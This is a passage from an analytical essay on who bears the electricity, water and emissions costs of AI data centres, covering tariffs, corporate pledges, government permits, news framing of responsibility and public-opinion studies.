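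Bowring's comparison also involves a moral choice. Removing air conditioners from the forecast instead of data centres would have lowered the price too, since at the peak a kilowatt of cooling needs the same power stations as a kilowatt of computing. We single out data centres because they are new. That seems fair to me when existing customers have already paid for the stations that serve them, but a family that moves to New Jersey is also new, and nobody proposes to charge it for a power plant. Size is a better reason to treat data centres differently, since one project can require equipment that the grid would not otherwise need.

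#### A forecast for Texas

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the effect of building all 371 data centres announced for Texas by 2030, which would have a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts. If the weather matched that of 2023, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about 16 dollars a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With weather from other years, the increase would be between 1.28 and 2.26 cents.

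Companies often announce data centres that they never build, so the full 38.9 gigawatts is probably too high. But even if they built only a quarter of it, wholesale prices in the model would still rise by 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if they built it all.

### Separate tariffs for very large users

State regulators can put data centres in their own customer class, under a large-load tariff. In the example of the small utility, the data centre would pay the 40 million dollars it costs to serve, or 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, and everyone else would still pay 10 cents. The tariff also needs a minimum payment. Without one, if the utility borrowed for thirty years to build the power station and the data centre closed after five, the remaining customers would owe the rest of the loan.

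Tariffs work less well where utilities buy electricity in a regional market. Zhou and colleagues attribute 68% of the increase in Texas to higher wholesale prices and 32% to the cost of strengthening the transmission network. Even if data centres paid the whole transmission cost, households would still pay 1.12 cents more, because the market price rises for every buyer. If data centres paid none of it, households would pay 1.87 cents more.

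New supply does more to protect households. When Zhou and colleagues let companies in their model build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. The model placed 26.9 gigawatts of new gas plants at 44 of the 51 grid points where data centres connect. These plants would limit the rise in bills but harm the climate and perhaps the air nearby. A rule that protects only bills can therefore increase pollution, unless it is combined with a charge on emissions.

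Tariffs also come too late if customers have already paid for data centres that exist only in a forecast. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked for the December auction to be delayed until PJM had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*). PJM has proposed a separate backstop auction to fill the shortfall, but concedes that it will work only if states protect their own customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

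### Water on the hottest day

Water utilities face a similar problem, which yearly totals hide. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, project that American data centres will take only 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030. Data centres take most of this water in hot weather, when evaporative cooling runs hardest. A data centre's use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. For other customers the ratio is about 1.5 to 2.5, according to Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*.

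A data centre and a neighbourhood might each use an average of one million litres of water a day. If the data centre's peak daily use is eight times its average and the neighbourhood's is twice its average, the utility needs pumps, pipes and treatment works that can supply eight million litres a day to the data centre and two million to the neighbourhood. If both were billed by the litre, they would pay the same, and the neighbourhood would help pay for the extra capacity built for the data centre's peak, which stands idle for most of the year.

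Han and colleagues estimate that data centres in the United States will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030. New York City uses about 3.8 billion litres on an average day. If the industry used 10% less water for each unit of computing every year, it would need 0.9 to 2.3 billion litres a day of new capacity. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at around 10 billion dollars, or up to 58 billion if computing grows fast. The large technology companies could afford that, but many of the small utilities that would have to build it could not.

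The burden also varies widely between sites. Akinade and colleagues, who share an author with Han's team, compared ten American sites and found that the water a single data centre evaporates on its peak day ranged from 0.2% to 134% of what the local utility can deliver. At 134%, no tariff is enough, because the utility cannot supply that much water.

Companies have paid for some water upgrades. Han and colleagues describe a technology company that committed up to 400 million dollars to public water systems near its new data centres in Louisiana, and a Wisconsin developer that paid more than 100 million for upgrades prompted by its request for 4.5 million litres a day. In Indiana, taxpayers are paying part of the cost of a project of over a billion dollars, at least until water sales repay the state. The project will supply 95 million litres a day to a development district, nearly a third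 of it for one company's data centre.

Saving water can also mean using more electricity. At the Louisiana sites, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% during summer peaks compared with dry cooling. A town that supplies the water may have to build a reservoir, but refusing may raise costs for everyone who shares the grid. Han and colleagues recommend that utilities and grid operators plan together, which they would need to do to find the cheaper option. They also want data center operators to report peak use and to add as much capacity to the local system as they take from it.

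### What the companies have promised

In January 2026, Microsoft published a five-point plan, *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*. The company promised to ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, to pay for the water upgrades they need, and not to ask towns for lower property taxes. It said that asking the public to carry the added cost would be "unfair and politically unrealistic" when the industry is so profitable. Microsoft therefore accepts the polluter pays principle, at least for electricity bills.

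By its own account in *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the Midwest, more than twice what it uses there. It also says it is paying over 25 million dollars for water and sewer works near its data centre in Leesburg, Virginia, and has helped to fund a water tower in Iowa. Its promise to replenish more water than it withdraws, in the same districts, does not solve the peak problem, because restoring a wetland, for example, does not increase the capacity of the town's pipes. Repairing leaks in the town's network does help on the hottest day, and Microsoft does some of that too.

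The plan is not binding. Microsoft supports a rate for "Very Large Customers" in Wisconsin, and such a rate becomes binding once state regulators approve it and the utility can charge it.

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge to President Trump (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to build, bring or buy the power they need, and to pay for that power and the lines that deliver it whether or not they use them. Paying regardless of use would solve the problem of data centres that close early, but the companies agreed only to "voluntarily negotiate" the rates that would put this promise into effect.

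The pledge is voluntary and has no legal force, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). By July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed it. The president promised that bills would fall, but Boak and Daly said it was unclear whether consumers would save anything. None of the five commitments mentions emissions, so a company could keep all of them while burning gas.

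Congress came close to turning part of the pledge into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have set a federal standard under which very large electricity users pay the full extra cost of the power stations and lines they need (Jones, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, 2026). The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026. Two weeks later Senate Democrats blocked it, calling it little more than political messaging (National Journal, *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, 2026).

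The blocked bill may matter less than the vote suggests. Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) thought it would largely reinforce what states were already doing with their own tariffs. It would have amended a 1978 law whose standards state regulators have traditionally had to consider but could reject. *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) supports the principle but objects to singling out data centres. The objection is reasonable, since an aluminium smelter that needs a new power station imposes the same cost.

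### Governments as regulators and hosts

Governments decide whether a data centre may open and on what terms, and many gain tax revenue and jobs from it. Critics hold the companies responsible partly because they have control and benefit, and both reasons apply to governments too. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because the council that protects the local aquifer often needs the revenue.

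Permits are the most direct tool. In Chile, an environmental court partly overturned Google's permit in 2024. In Uruguay, Google switched a planned data centre to air cooling after a severe drought and public opposition to the 7.6 million litres of drinking water it would have used each day. Akinade and colleagues, who describe both cases, note that as of 2025 no government had a water permit designed for data centres. Authorities also tend to assess each project separately, so ten projects that each take 9% of a town's spare capacity could all be approved, although together they would use 90% of it.

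Tax breaks can undo what a tariff achieves. If a company pays 25 million dollars for a town's water system and the town forgives 30 million in property tax, the residents end up paying for the system themselves. Microsoft has promised not to ask for lower property taxes, but the promise does not cover the sales-tax exemptions on servers that many American states offer. Towns that compete for a project are in the same kind of race as rival AI companies, and only a state or national rule against tax breaks can end it.

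A town may still reasonably want a data centre. Microsoft reports that yearly property-tax revenue in the county around Quincy, Washington, has more than tripled in two decades, from about $60 million to over $180 million, and that the share of Quincy's residents in poverty fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. These figures do not show how much of the improvement the company caused, but revenue on that scale can pay for a hospital. If residents understand the burdens and agree to them, the complaint that a company imposed them without asking largely no longer applies. But residents cannot agree on behalf of people elsewhere who share the grid or are affected by the emissions.

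Ireland and the Netherlands have imposed moratoriums on new data centres, and Watten and colleagues report that some American towns have too and that state legislators have proposed bans. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the metered electricity, a pause gives the grid time to catch up. But a moratorium may send projects elsewhere, which helps if they move from a desert to a wet region with hydropower and does harm if they move to a coal-heavy grid with weaker rules. Akinade and colleagues cite a study in which a data centre's location affected water stress thousands of times more than its cooling technology did. A government that blocks construction in one place therefore does more good if it also says where companies may build.

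## How news coverage assigns responsibility

Most people learn about data centres from the news. Reporters have limited space, so they have to decide whether a story is about a company, a town, a government or the reader. Communication researchers call the result a frame.

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the best-known definition of framing in 1993. He wrote that writers frame a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, which promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. What they omit matters as much as what they include. Three of these four elements assign a kind of responsibility. Explaining causes assigns causal responsibility, moral judgement assigns blame, and proposing a remedy assigns remedial responsibility. A journalist can therefore blame companies for their secrecy and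 still ask readers to solve the problem in the same article.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar, in his 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?*, distinguished episodic from thematic television news and thought the difference affected whom viewers held responsible. An episodic report on poverty might follow one family through a winter, while a thematic report might examine wages and welfare rules. An episodic report on data centres might focus on a family whose well has turned brown. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* (Shah, 2026) is closer to the thematic form because it treats local protests as a national trend.

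### The cost of your prompt

On 24 June, the Associated Press published a story by Seth Borenstein (2026) that many outlets reprinted. ABC News ran it under the headline "AI is an energy and water hog", followed by "here's what you can do to counter that". In that headline, AI causes the problem, the reader has to act, and no company is mentioned. The Winnipeg Free Press filed the story under arts and life.

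Borenstein also opens with the reader, writing that "every online query is increasing our environmental footprint". He then reports that AI companies are not transparent about what they use, and continues, "So each time you turn to the internet and seek an AI-fueled response", it consumes precious resources. The "so" is odd, since a company's secrecy is a reason to question the company and does not make a query use more electricity.

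The Washington Times copy has five subheadings that ABC's copy lacks. The first is "Use AI less", and the others cover the environmental footprint of a query, the lack of transparency, ways to opt out, and the power of consumers and neighbours. Only the subheading on transparency is about the companies alone.

The experts in the story hold companies more responsible than the headline suggests. Mosharaf Chowdhury, a University of Michigan computer scientist who tracks the energy use of openly available models, told Borenstein that users have "absolutely no control" except to refuse AI, and that companies force it on them even then. Luccioni said that AI answers should be opt-in. She also explained that people can avoid them in Google by adding "-ai" to a search or choosing the "Web" option. This is probably the story's most useful advice, because it lets the student refuse the unrequested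 summary.

Borenstein's story mentions no law or regulator, and no university or employer that buys AI for thousands of people. He writes that all data centres used 448 TWh in 2025, and that ChatGPT gives 2.5 billion answers a day, each using as much electricity as an efficient light bulb does in two and a half minutes, but he doesn't compare the two figures. With a 10-watt bulb, those answers come to about 0.38 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the total. Without that comparison, readers could easily conclude that chatbot questions account for most of the 448 TWh.

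Other outlets use the same frame. *How to use AI more sensibly* (Mirjalili, 2026), published a day later, warns in its standfirst that millions of small, unnecessary requests can add up. Stacker's *Using AI chatbots?* (2026) offers four ways to reduce their energy use. Such articles have a purpose, since readers can change a setting but cannot redesign a data centre. They mislead mainly when a reader sees no other coverage of the subject, because their advice concerns the smallest part of the footprint.

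### The technology giant and the town

In October, the New Republic, an American magazine, published Monica Potts's *They Retired Here for a Country Idyll. But Meta Had Other Plans* (2026). The headline names the company, and the line beneath it reads, "Life wasn't like this until the data center came along." The article tells the story of Jeff and Beverly Morris, who bought a house on six acres in Mansfield, Georgia, in 2016. A Meta data centre now stands across the road, and they say their well water has been murky since its construction. Each morning they fill a 55-gallon tank (about 210 litres) at a neighbour's house for their two horses.

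In this frame, Meta caused the harm, is to blame for it, and should put it right. This fits what Young calls the liability model, which has a culprit and a victim. It also shows that an episodic report need not turn attention towards individual conduct, because the individuals here are the people who suffer.

*Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (Jackson and Hansen, 2026) reports that the Morrises and three other families sued Meta in September. They allege that clearing trees, blasting and digging disturbed the aquifer and sent silt into their wells, but not that the data centre's cooling drained the wells. If they are right, Meta harmed them badly, but building a warehouse of the same size might have done the same, so the case is poor evidence of how much water AI consumes. Meta calls the lawsuit baseless. It says that all the water it uses comes from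 a local utility, and that a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' land.

The families also sued the development authority of four counties, a public body that manages the industrial park and gave Meta tax incentives. According to the complaint, the counties receive up to $5 million a year from Meta. Coverage that presents a conflict between a large company and a town tends to leave out the town's own government, which gains from the project and may have had the power to attach conditions. Jackson and Hansen do include it, so the omission results from how the story is framed rather than from the facts.

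The coverage also leaves out users. Meta broke ground on the project in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and its data centres serve Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so AI cannot have been the only reason for building it. Jackson and Hansen present the lawsuit as part of a revolt against AI, and in a sense it is, since the AI boom is why such disputes now get national attention. But many of the people who read about the Morrises on their phones presumably use the services the project was built for.

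### The race that makes growth unavoidable

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026), an article in Singapore's Straits Times, reports that China is building power stations far faster than the United States. It quotes OpenAI as warning that an "electron gap" threatens American leadership in AI, and complaining that regulation has American energy construction in a "chokehold". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Congress in 2025 that America needed energy quickly, "renewable, non-renewable, whatever".

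Some coverage presents the problem as a shortage of electricity for AI, caused by slow permits and old grids, which governments should fix. This makes governments responsible for supplying AI with power rather than for limiting its footprint. It also makes the companies seem to have no choice, and the people who live near the new power stations are easy to overlook. Those who make this argument often have a commercial interest in it. OpenAI needs the power, and *The AI race will be won or lost on power infrastructure* (Simonian, 2026) is an opinion piece by the marketing chief of an energy company.

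Tian and Wen's figures do not show that growth must be dirty or that total generation decides the race. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. The difference is nearly fourteen times the 448 TWh that Borenstein gives for all the world's data centres, so most of it must power factories, homes and other uses. Tian and Wen themselves say that the United States is constrained by connections and equipment. New transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight years to build, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Removing environmental rules for power stations would not speed up the supply of components such as transformers.

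China also aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, with two-thirds of the growth from renewable sources. The remaining 500 gigawatts could still cause heavy emissions if much of it burns coal. But the country that supposedly leads on electricity is not taking Schmidt's "whatever" approach to energy sources, and countries racing to add capacity can still choose which sources to build. Fox News' *US adversary turns up the heat on America’s AI lead* (2026) adds in its summary that a shortage of chips holds China back, so electricity is only one part of the contest.

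Competition between countries works much like competition between companies. It can excuse a government for not slowing down alone, but it does not excuse a bad site or a wasteful cooling system. It is also a reason to seek an agreement with the rival, which writers overlook when they treat the race as inevitable.

### How 3 watt-hours reached the press

The prompt frame depends on an estimate of energy use per request, and for two years the usual figure for ChatGPT was 3 Wh, "ten times a Google search". Luccioni and colleagues found that this estimate combined John Hennessy's 2023 remark to the news agency Reuters about the cost of AI answers with Google's 2009 figure for a search. Alex de Vries-Gao published the combined estimate in the journal *Joule* in October 2023. The American broadcaster NPR, a news feature in *Nature* and a report by the Electric Power Research Institute then repeated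 it.

The Reuters headline called AI a "billion-dollar search problem", which suggests that Hennessy was talking about money. The Google figure was fourteen years old when de Vries-Gao used it, and search engines had changed considerably since. The 3 Wh figure came from Hennessy's ratio, so it added no evidence beyond his remark, though readers who saw "3 Wh" in one article and "ten times a Google search" in another may have thought that one confirmed the other.

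The figure of 3 Wh was badly sourced, but it may not have been too high for a chatbot in 2023, since Google's own account implies that its median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. By 2025 the 3 Wh figure was far too high, and newspapers were still printing it. If reporters had known that it was based on a remark from 2023, they would have had a reason to ask whether it was out of date.

Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and examined 100 articles published by 11 April 2025 to see how far the claim had spread.

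| What the article did | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeated the 3 Wh figure or "ten times a Google search" | 53% |
| Gave another precise figure for a query | 22% |
| Gave only worldwide figures for data centres | 11% |
| Discussed something else, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek | 8% |
| Called for transparency or caution | 5% |

Luccioni and colleagues report that 75% of articles gave an energy figure for a query, and that none of these mentioned any uncertainty or cited a source. This is surprising, and the researchers may have put each article in a single category, so that one with both a figure and a warning had to count as one or the other. Their search phrase also favoured articles about single queries, so the 53% does not describe all coverage of AI and the environment. The count is still good evidence that reporters who wrote about a query's energy use mostly repeated one another.

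Nine of the 100 articles also repeated an older claim, that training a language model emits as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues; Strubell is also one of Luccioni's co-authors. The five-car figure of 284 tonnes was for an unusual procedure that automatically tries many model designs, while the smallest training job in the same paper emitted about 12 kilograms. Karen Hao, then at *MIT Technology Review*, put the comparison in a headline with the word "can", and later writers treated it as typical. The 284-tonne figure is far too low for today's largest models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times as much.

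Reporters have had better figures to cite since the companies began publishing their own in mid-2025. Borenstein's June 2026 story improves on most of the 100 articles. His light-bulb comparison works out to about 0.42 Wh, he cites the United Nations University report as his source, and he explains that outsiders have to estimate because companies disclose so little. One careful story does not show that coverage in general has improved, and the responsibility implied by its headline is the same despite the better figure.

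### What larger samples show

A few articles cannot show how common a frame is. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* and recorded whom the newspapers held responsible for creating and for solving ethical problems. The newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals.

The popularity of articles about prompts does not necessarily contradict this, because the study covers generative AI in general, including its effects on culture, politics and the economy. Most of these harms, such as job losses, cannot be divided among users, but a data centre's electricity use can be divided by the number of prompts, which makes the footprint unusually well suited to stories about personal conduct. The two newspapers also write for a particular readership, and advice on greener prompting may be more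 common in agency copy and lifestyle pages. In research of this kind, "society" usually includes both companies and governments, so the result would not show which of them the newspapers held responsible.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied a much larger sample of online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the harms of AI that each article described and sort them into seven categories. Its sorting mostly matched their own labels on 300 examples. One category, socioeconomic and environmental harm, appeared in 45% of South African articles that reported some harm from AI, 37% of American ones and 25% of Israeli ones.

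Among American outlets, those that a media-rating website classes as right-wing covered this category least, in 26% of their articles. Left-wing outlets covered it in 37% of theirs, and right-of-centre outlets covered it most, in 40%. The right-wing group is small, with about 460 of 7,893 articles.

The environmental part of this result is hard to isolate because the category combines electricity and water with inequality and lost jobs. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free websites, whereas the two newspapers Lee and Park studied both charge readers. Neither study shows how often the press holds users, companies or governments responsible for AI's environmental footprint.

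### Errors about water

Andy Masley complains that press coverage gives readers a false idea of where AI ranks among environmental problems. In *Requests for journalists covering AI and the environment*, he says he is not asking for kinder treatment of the industry.

Masley's best-known example comes from the journalist Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025). The book said that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. This comparison relied on a government document that gave the residents' use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. For about 88,000 residents, the uncorrected figure comes to 0.16 litres per person per day, which is less than a glass. Hao (2025) has since published a full correction, thanking Masley and accepting that a check on the document's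 numbers would have caught the mistake.

The corrected figures are 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre and 5.10 billion for the residents in 2019, so the data centre could use slightly more than the town. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, estimates that it would use about 22% as much as the town. The estimates differ largely because Hao's figure is for Google drawing water at its maximum rate, 169 litres a second, all year. Hao argues that nobody knows how far below the maximum an unbuilt data centre's use will be, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48% more.

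Masley's figure is probably closer to what the data centre would have used in a normal year. It implies average use of about a fifth of the maximum, which fits Akinade and colleagues' finding that peak-day use is often six times the average. But Hao's maximum matters to the engineers who size the pipes, and she does write that the data centre "could" use that much. Neither figure measures actual use, because Google dropped the project after a court told it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the aquifer, as WIRED (2025) reported.

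Hao's second correction concerned her claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027 (roughly 4 to 6 trillion litres). The researchers had estimated withdrawal, so her wording made the loss look far larger than they had claimed.

Errors can also make AI's water use look too low. According to Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10 to 50 ChatGPT queries use half a litre of water, and Ren later said this was too low by a factor of four. Companies have since published much lower figures, though they count different things. A reporter who asked Ren, the leading researcher in the field, could therefore have printed a number that looked far too low or far too high a year or two later.

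Concern about water may still be justified once such errors are corrected. Masley calculates, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that American data centres consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023. Fengqi You, an energy researcher at Cornell, agreed in WIRED that there is no nationwide crisis but expected big problems where water is already scarce. A national percentage cannot rule out a problem with a single aquifer or well, though such a problem is not enough to establish a national crisis.

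Secrecy explains some of the mistakes. WIRED reports that many companies use confidentiality agreements to hide basic facts about their projects. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought the state's main newspaper for months to keep a Google data centre's water use private, calling it a trade secret. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Hao discussed how companies enter communities through shell companies, which leaves residents unsure whom they are dealing with. Reporters then have to rely on permits and estimates, where a mistake in units is easy to make and hard to notice. Secrecy excuses honest uncertainty, but not a figure that a simple division would have shown to be wrong.

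### Claims that come from companies

Other critics think reporters are too trusting of the industry. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hanna Barakat, a researcher at a public-interest firm, counted the people who appeared in *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of those quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. She also noticed that the newspaper called industry staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

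Her percentages show whom reporters talked to, not whether they believed them, since a reporter criticising Google also has to quote Google. They also cover AI in general, over three months at one newspaper. Borenstein's story has the opposite balance. Only one of his five named speakers currently works in the data-centre business, and nobody speaks for Google or OpenAI. This keeps corporate reassurance out of the story, but it also means no company has to explain why it publishes so little.

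Company influence is clearer in the claim that AI could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues trace this claim to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and a 2023 report by the same firm that Google commissioned. The consultants based the estimate on their experience with clients and published no calculation showing how they got from single projects to the whole world. News outlets repeated it anyway. If the claim were true, AI could prevent very roughly 50 to 100 times the carbon dioxide emissions that Aczel and colleagues estimate it caused in 2025, and the question of who is responsible for the footprint would seem much less urgent.

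Such weak support is typical, according to a report described in SEJ's *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*, a news digest for environmental journalists. Of 154 claims that AI will benefit the climate, only a quarter cited academic research, and a third came with no evidence. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, but a poorly sourced number can circulate for years, as the 3 Wh figure has, and a company can promote a flattering one with far more money than its critics have.

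Accurate claims can also mislead. In November 2025 the leaders of a new industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, wrote for Fox News that data centres use less water than America's golf courses. WIRED's figures support this, since the country's 16,000 courses could use at least 1.6 billion gallons a day, over six times Masley's figure for all American data centres in 2023. One of the writers, former senator Kyrsten Sinema, was also promoting a data centre in Arizona that faced local opposition, partly over water. People living near that site need to know how much water it would take on the hottest day and how much their utility can supply.

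## What framing does to public judgement

An article advising readers to shorten their prompts and an article about a family's murky well place responsibility on different people, but the difference matters only if it changes what readers think or do. News coverage may reflect what people already think, because editors publish what interests their readers. Coverage may also shape what people think, and its framing may change what they do, such as which AI model they choose. A survey can show that coverage and opinion agree, but not which came first. To establish that a frame changes opinion or behaviour, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns what each participant reads.

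### Whom people name

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans to say in their own words who should address the harms of generative AI. Participants could name several parties.

| Party named | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

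Neither governments nor companies reached a majority, but participants named companies four times as often as users. Almost 30% thought several parties should deal with the harms together. The question concerned remedial responsibility, so we can infer little about blame from the answers. Nobody prompted participants to consider users, so many who left them out might have agreed, if asked, that users have some responsibility.

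Li and colleagues' survey covered the harms of AI in general. Its scenarios involved invented facts, leaked personal details and cheating, but left out electricity and water because these seldom show up in a single exchange with a chatbot. Some participants raised them anyway and tended to look to governments and companies for a remedy. One wanted developers to "lessen their reliance on water". They expected users mainly to check the chatbot's answers.

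Li and colleagues also had an unusual sample. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 85% of their participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. People who use a product a lot may be reluctant to hold its users responsible. Li and colleagues also cite an online survey by David and colleagues, in which Americans assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. How people rank the parties evidently depends on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question.

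Many people may leave users out when they assign responsibility because they don't see their own connection to the footprint. In Australia, researchers including the sociologist Deborah Lupton held online focus groups with adults from cities and regional areas, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs* (2026). Participants had learned from the news and social media that AI uses a lot of electricity and water, but few had considered how their own use contributed. "I always think of it as a tiny thing in your phone," one said. The centre doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are better for learning how people reason than for measuring how common that reasoning is.

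The participants remembered vivid comparisons best, and those were badly wrong. One was that generating a sentence with a chatbot is like pouring five litres of water down the drain. That is about 19,000 times the 0.26 millilitres Google reports for its median prompt, and about 110 times Mistral's broader figure for a whole page of text. After the researchers showed them pictures of server farms and electronic waste dumps, several participants said they had reconsidered using AI for trivial tasks. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the pictures, the discussion or a wish to please the researchers changed their minds.

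### Concern, coverage and an experiment

In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and two research centres, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). Electricity prices and local water supplies were among the main worries (Shah, 2026, *Both Democrats and Republicans Are Increasingly Worried About AI's Environmental Impact*).

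News coverage could have caused the rise, but so could the data centres themselves. Eriech Tapia, whom Ramakrishnan and Sanders interviewed, had just driven past a long row of them in Virginia. The ranking of people's worries points more strongly to news coverage. McDermott and Sanders reported that Americans in the 2025 poll worried more about AI's environmental impact than about that of meat or aviation. Aviation emits about 2.5% of the world's carbon dioxide, roughly 35 times AI's share in 2024 on Masley's figures. Heavy coverage would explain this order well, but people may also worry more about something that is new, growing fast and being built near their homes.

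Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text or none. They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance, and the IZA economics institute in Bonn published it as *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. An alarming text compared AI's possible electricity use with that of whole countries, while an encouraging one described how AI could cut the energy that American buildings use. Some readers saw a scientist given as the source and others a news outlet, but this made almost no difference.

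Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The encouraging text raised the average by about 21 points and the alarming text lowered it by about 29. The alarming text also raised participants' support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from 41.7 to about 47 on a similar scale, and lowered their expected chatbot use by 9 points.

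Coverage can shape opinion, at least for a few minutes. The effect on support for regulation was small, with a p-value of 0.027. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.054, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. The effect on beliefs was much larger and leaves no such doubt.

The alarming text put the electricity use of AI in every Google search at 29.2 TWh a year, which now looks far too high. The IEA estimates that all the world's web searches use under 4 TWh. The higher estimate came from the same 2023 article by de Vries-Gao that spread the 3 Wh figure. A mistaken number from the press can therefore change what people believe about AI, and probably which laws they support.

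The experiment did not test who people think is responsible, because neither text named a culprit. No published experiment appears to have compared readers of an article that blames technology companies for AI's footprint with readers of one that blames users. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only about one in eight used a survey experiment, and the review's list of topics has no category for the environment.

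Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people across four groups (companies, users, both and no article), since Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group to detect a small effect. At the 75 cents they paid each participant, it would cost only around 1,200 dollars before fees.

### Machines that work by themselves

The closest evidence on responsibility concerns other automated products. *Not my responsibility* (Puntiroli, Pino and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments in which people chose between versions of a machine that used more or less energy. Some read a description stressing that the machine would do the work for them (the "autonomy frame"), while others read that its makers had designed it to save energy. In two of the experiments, other participants considered a version they would have to operate themselves. Afterwards, everyone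 rated how far they would leave responsibility for the machine's energy use to the machine.

| Product | Participants | Rise in rating, autonomy frame | Rise in rating, energy frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | 367 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Cooking machine | 283 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Image-recognition program | 330 | no manual version to compare | no manual version to compare |

The rises are relative to the manual version. For the car, automation reduced people's sense of responsibility by the same amount whichever description they read. For the image-recognition program, the two descriptions also led to similar ratings. Only for the cooking machine is there any sign that stressing autonomy reduced it further. So automation seems to reduce people's sense of responsibility, and the wording adds little.

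The wording changed what people chose. For the car, people given the autonomy frame picked a version about half a step more powerful than those offered the manual car did, and people given the energy frame picked one about half a step less powerful. Half a step is about eight horsepower if the seven versions were evenly spaced. Puntiroli and colleagues think a weaker sense of responsibility partly explains the choices made under the autonomy frame. But participants rated their responsibility after choosing, so someone who had picked a powerful car may have played it down to justify the choice.

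The image-recognition program is the most similar to a chatbot. It solved the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and participants knew that the faster versions used more computing. They had to wait between 3 and 21 seconds, depending on the version they chose. Those who read the energy frame accepted about two more seconds of waiting on average. This is a change in real behaviour, but it is small and the task was artificial.

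How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of use. A student who types every question is more like someone operating a machine by hand, while a programmer who leaves an agent running is much closer to the owner of an automatic car. Companies sell agents on the promise that they work alone. If the results carry over, people will feel least responsible for the uses that consume the most. But nobody has tested this with agents, and all the participants were paid online volunteers who did not represent the wider population. The rating also compared only the user and the machine, so people who felt that the car was responsible for its energy use may not have thought about its maker.

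### Energy labels and displays for AI

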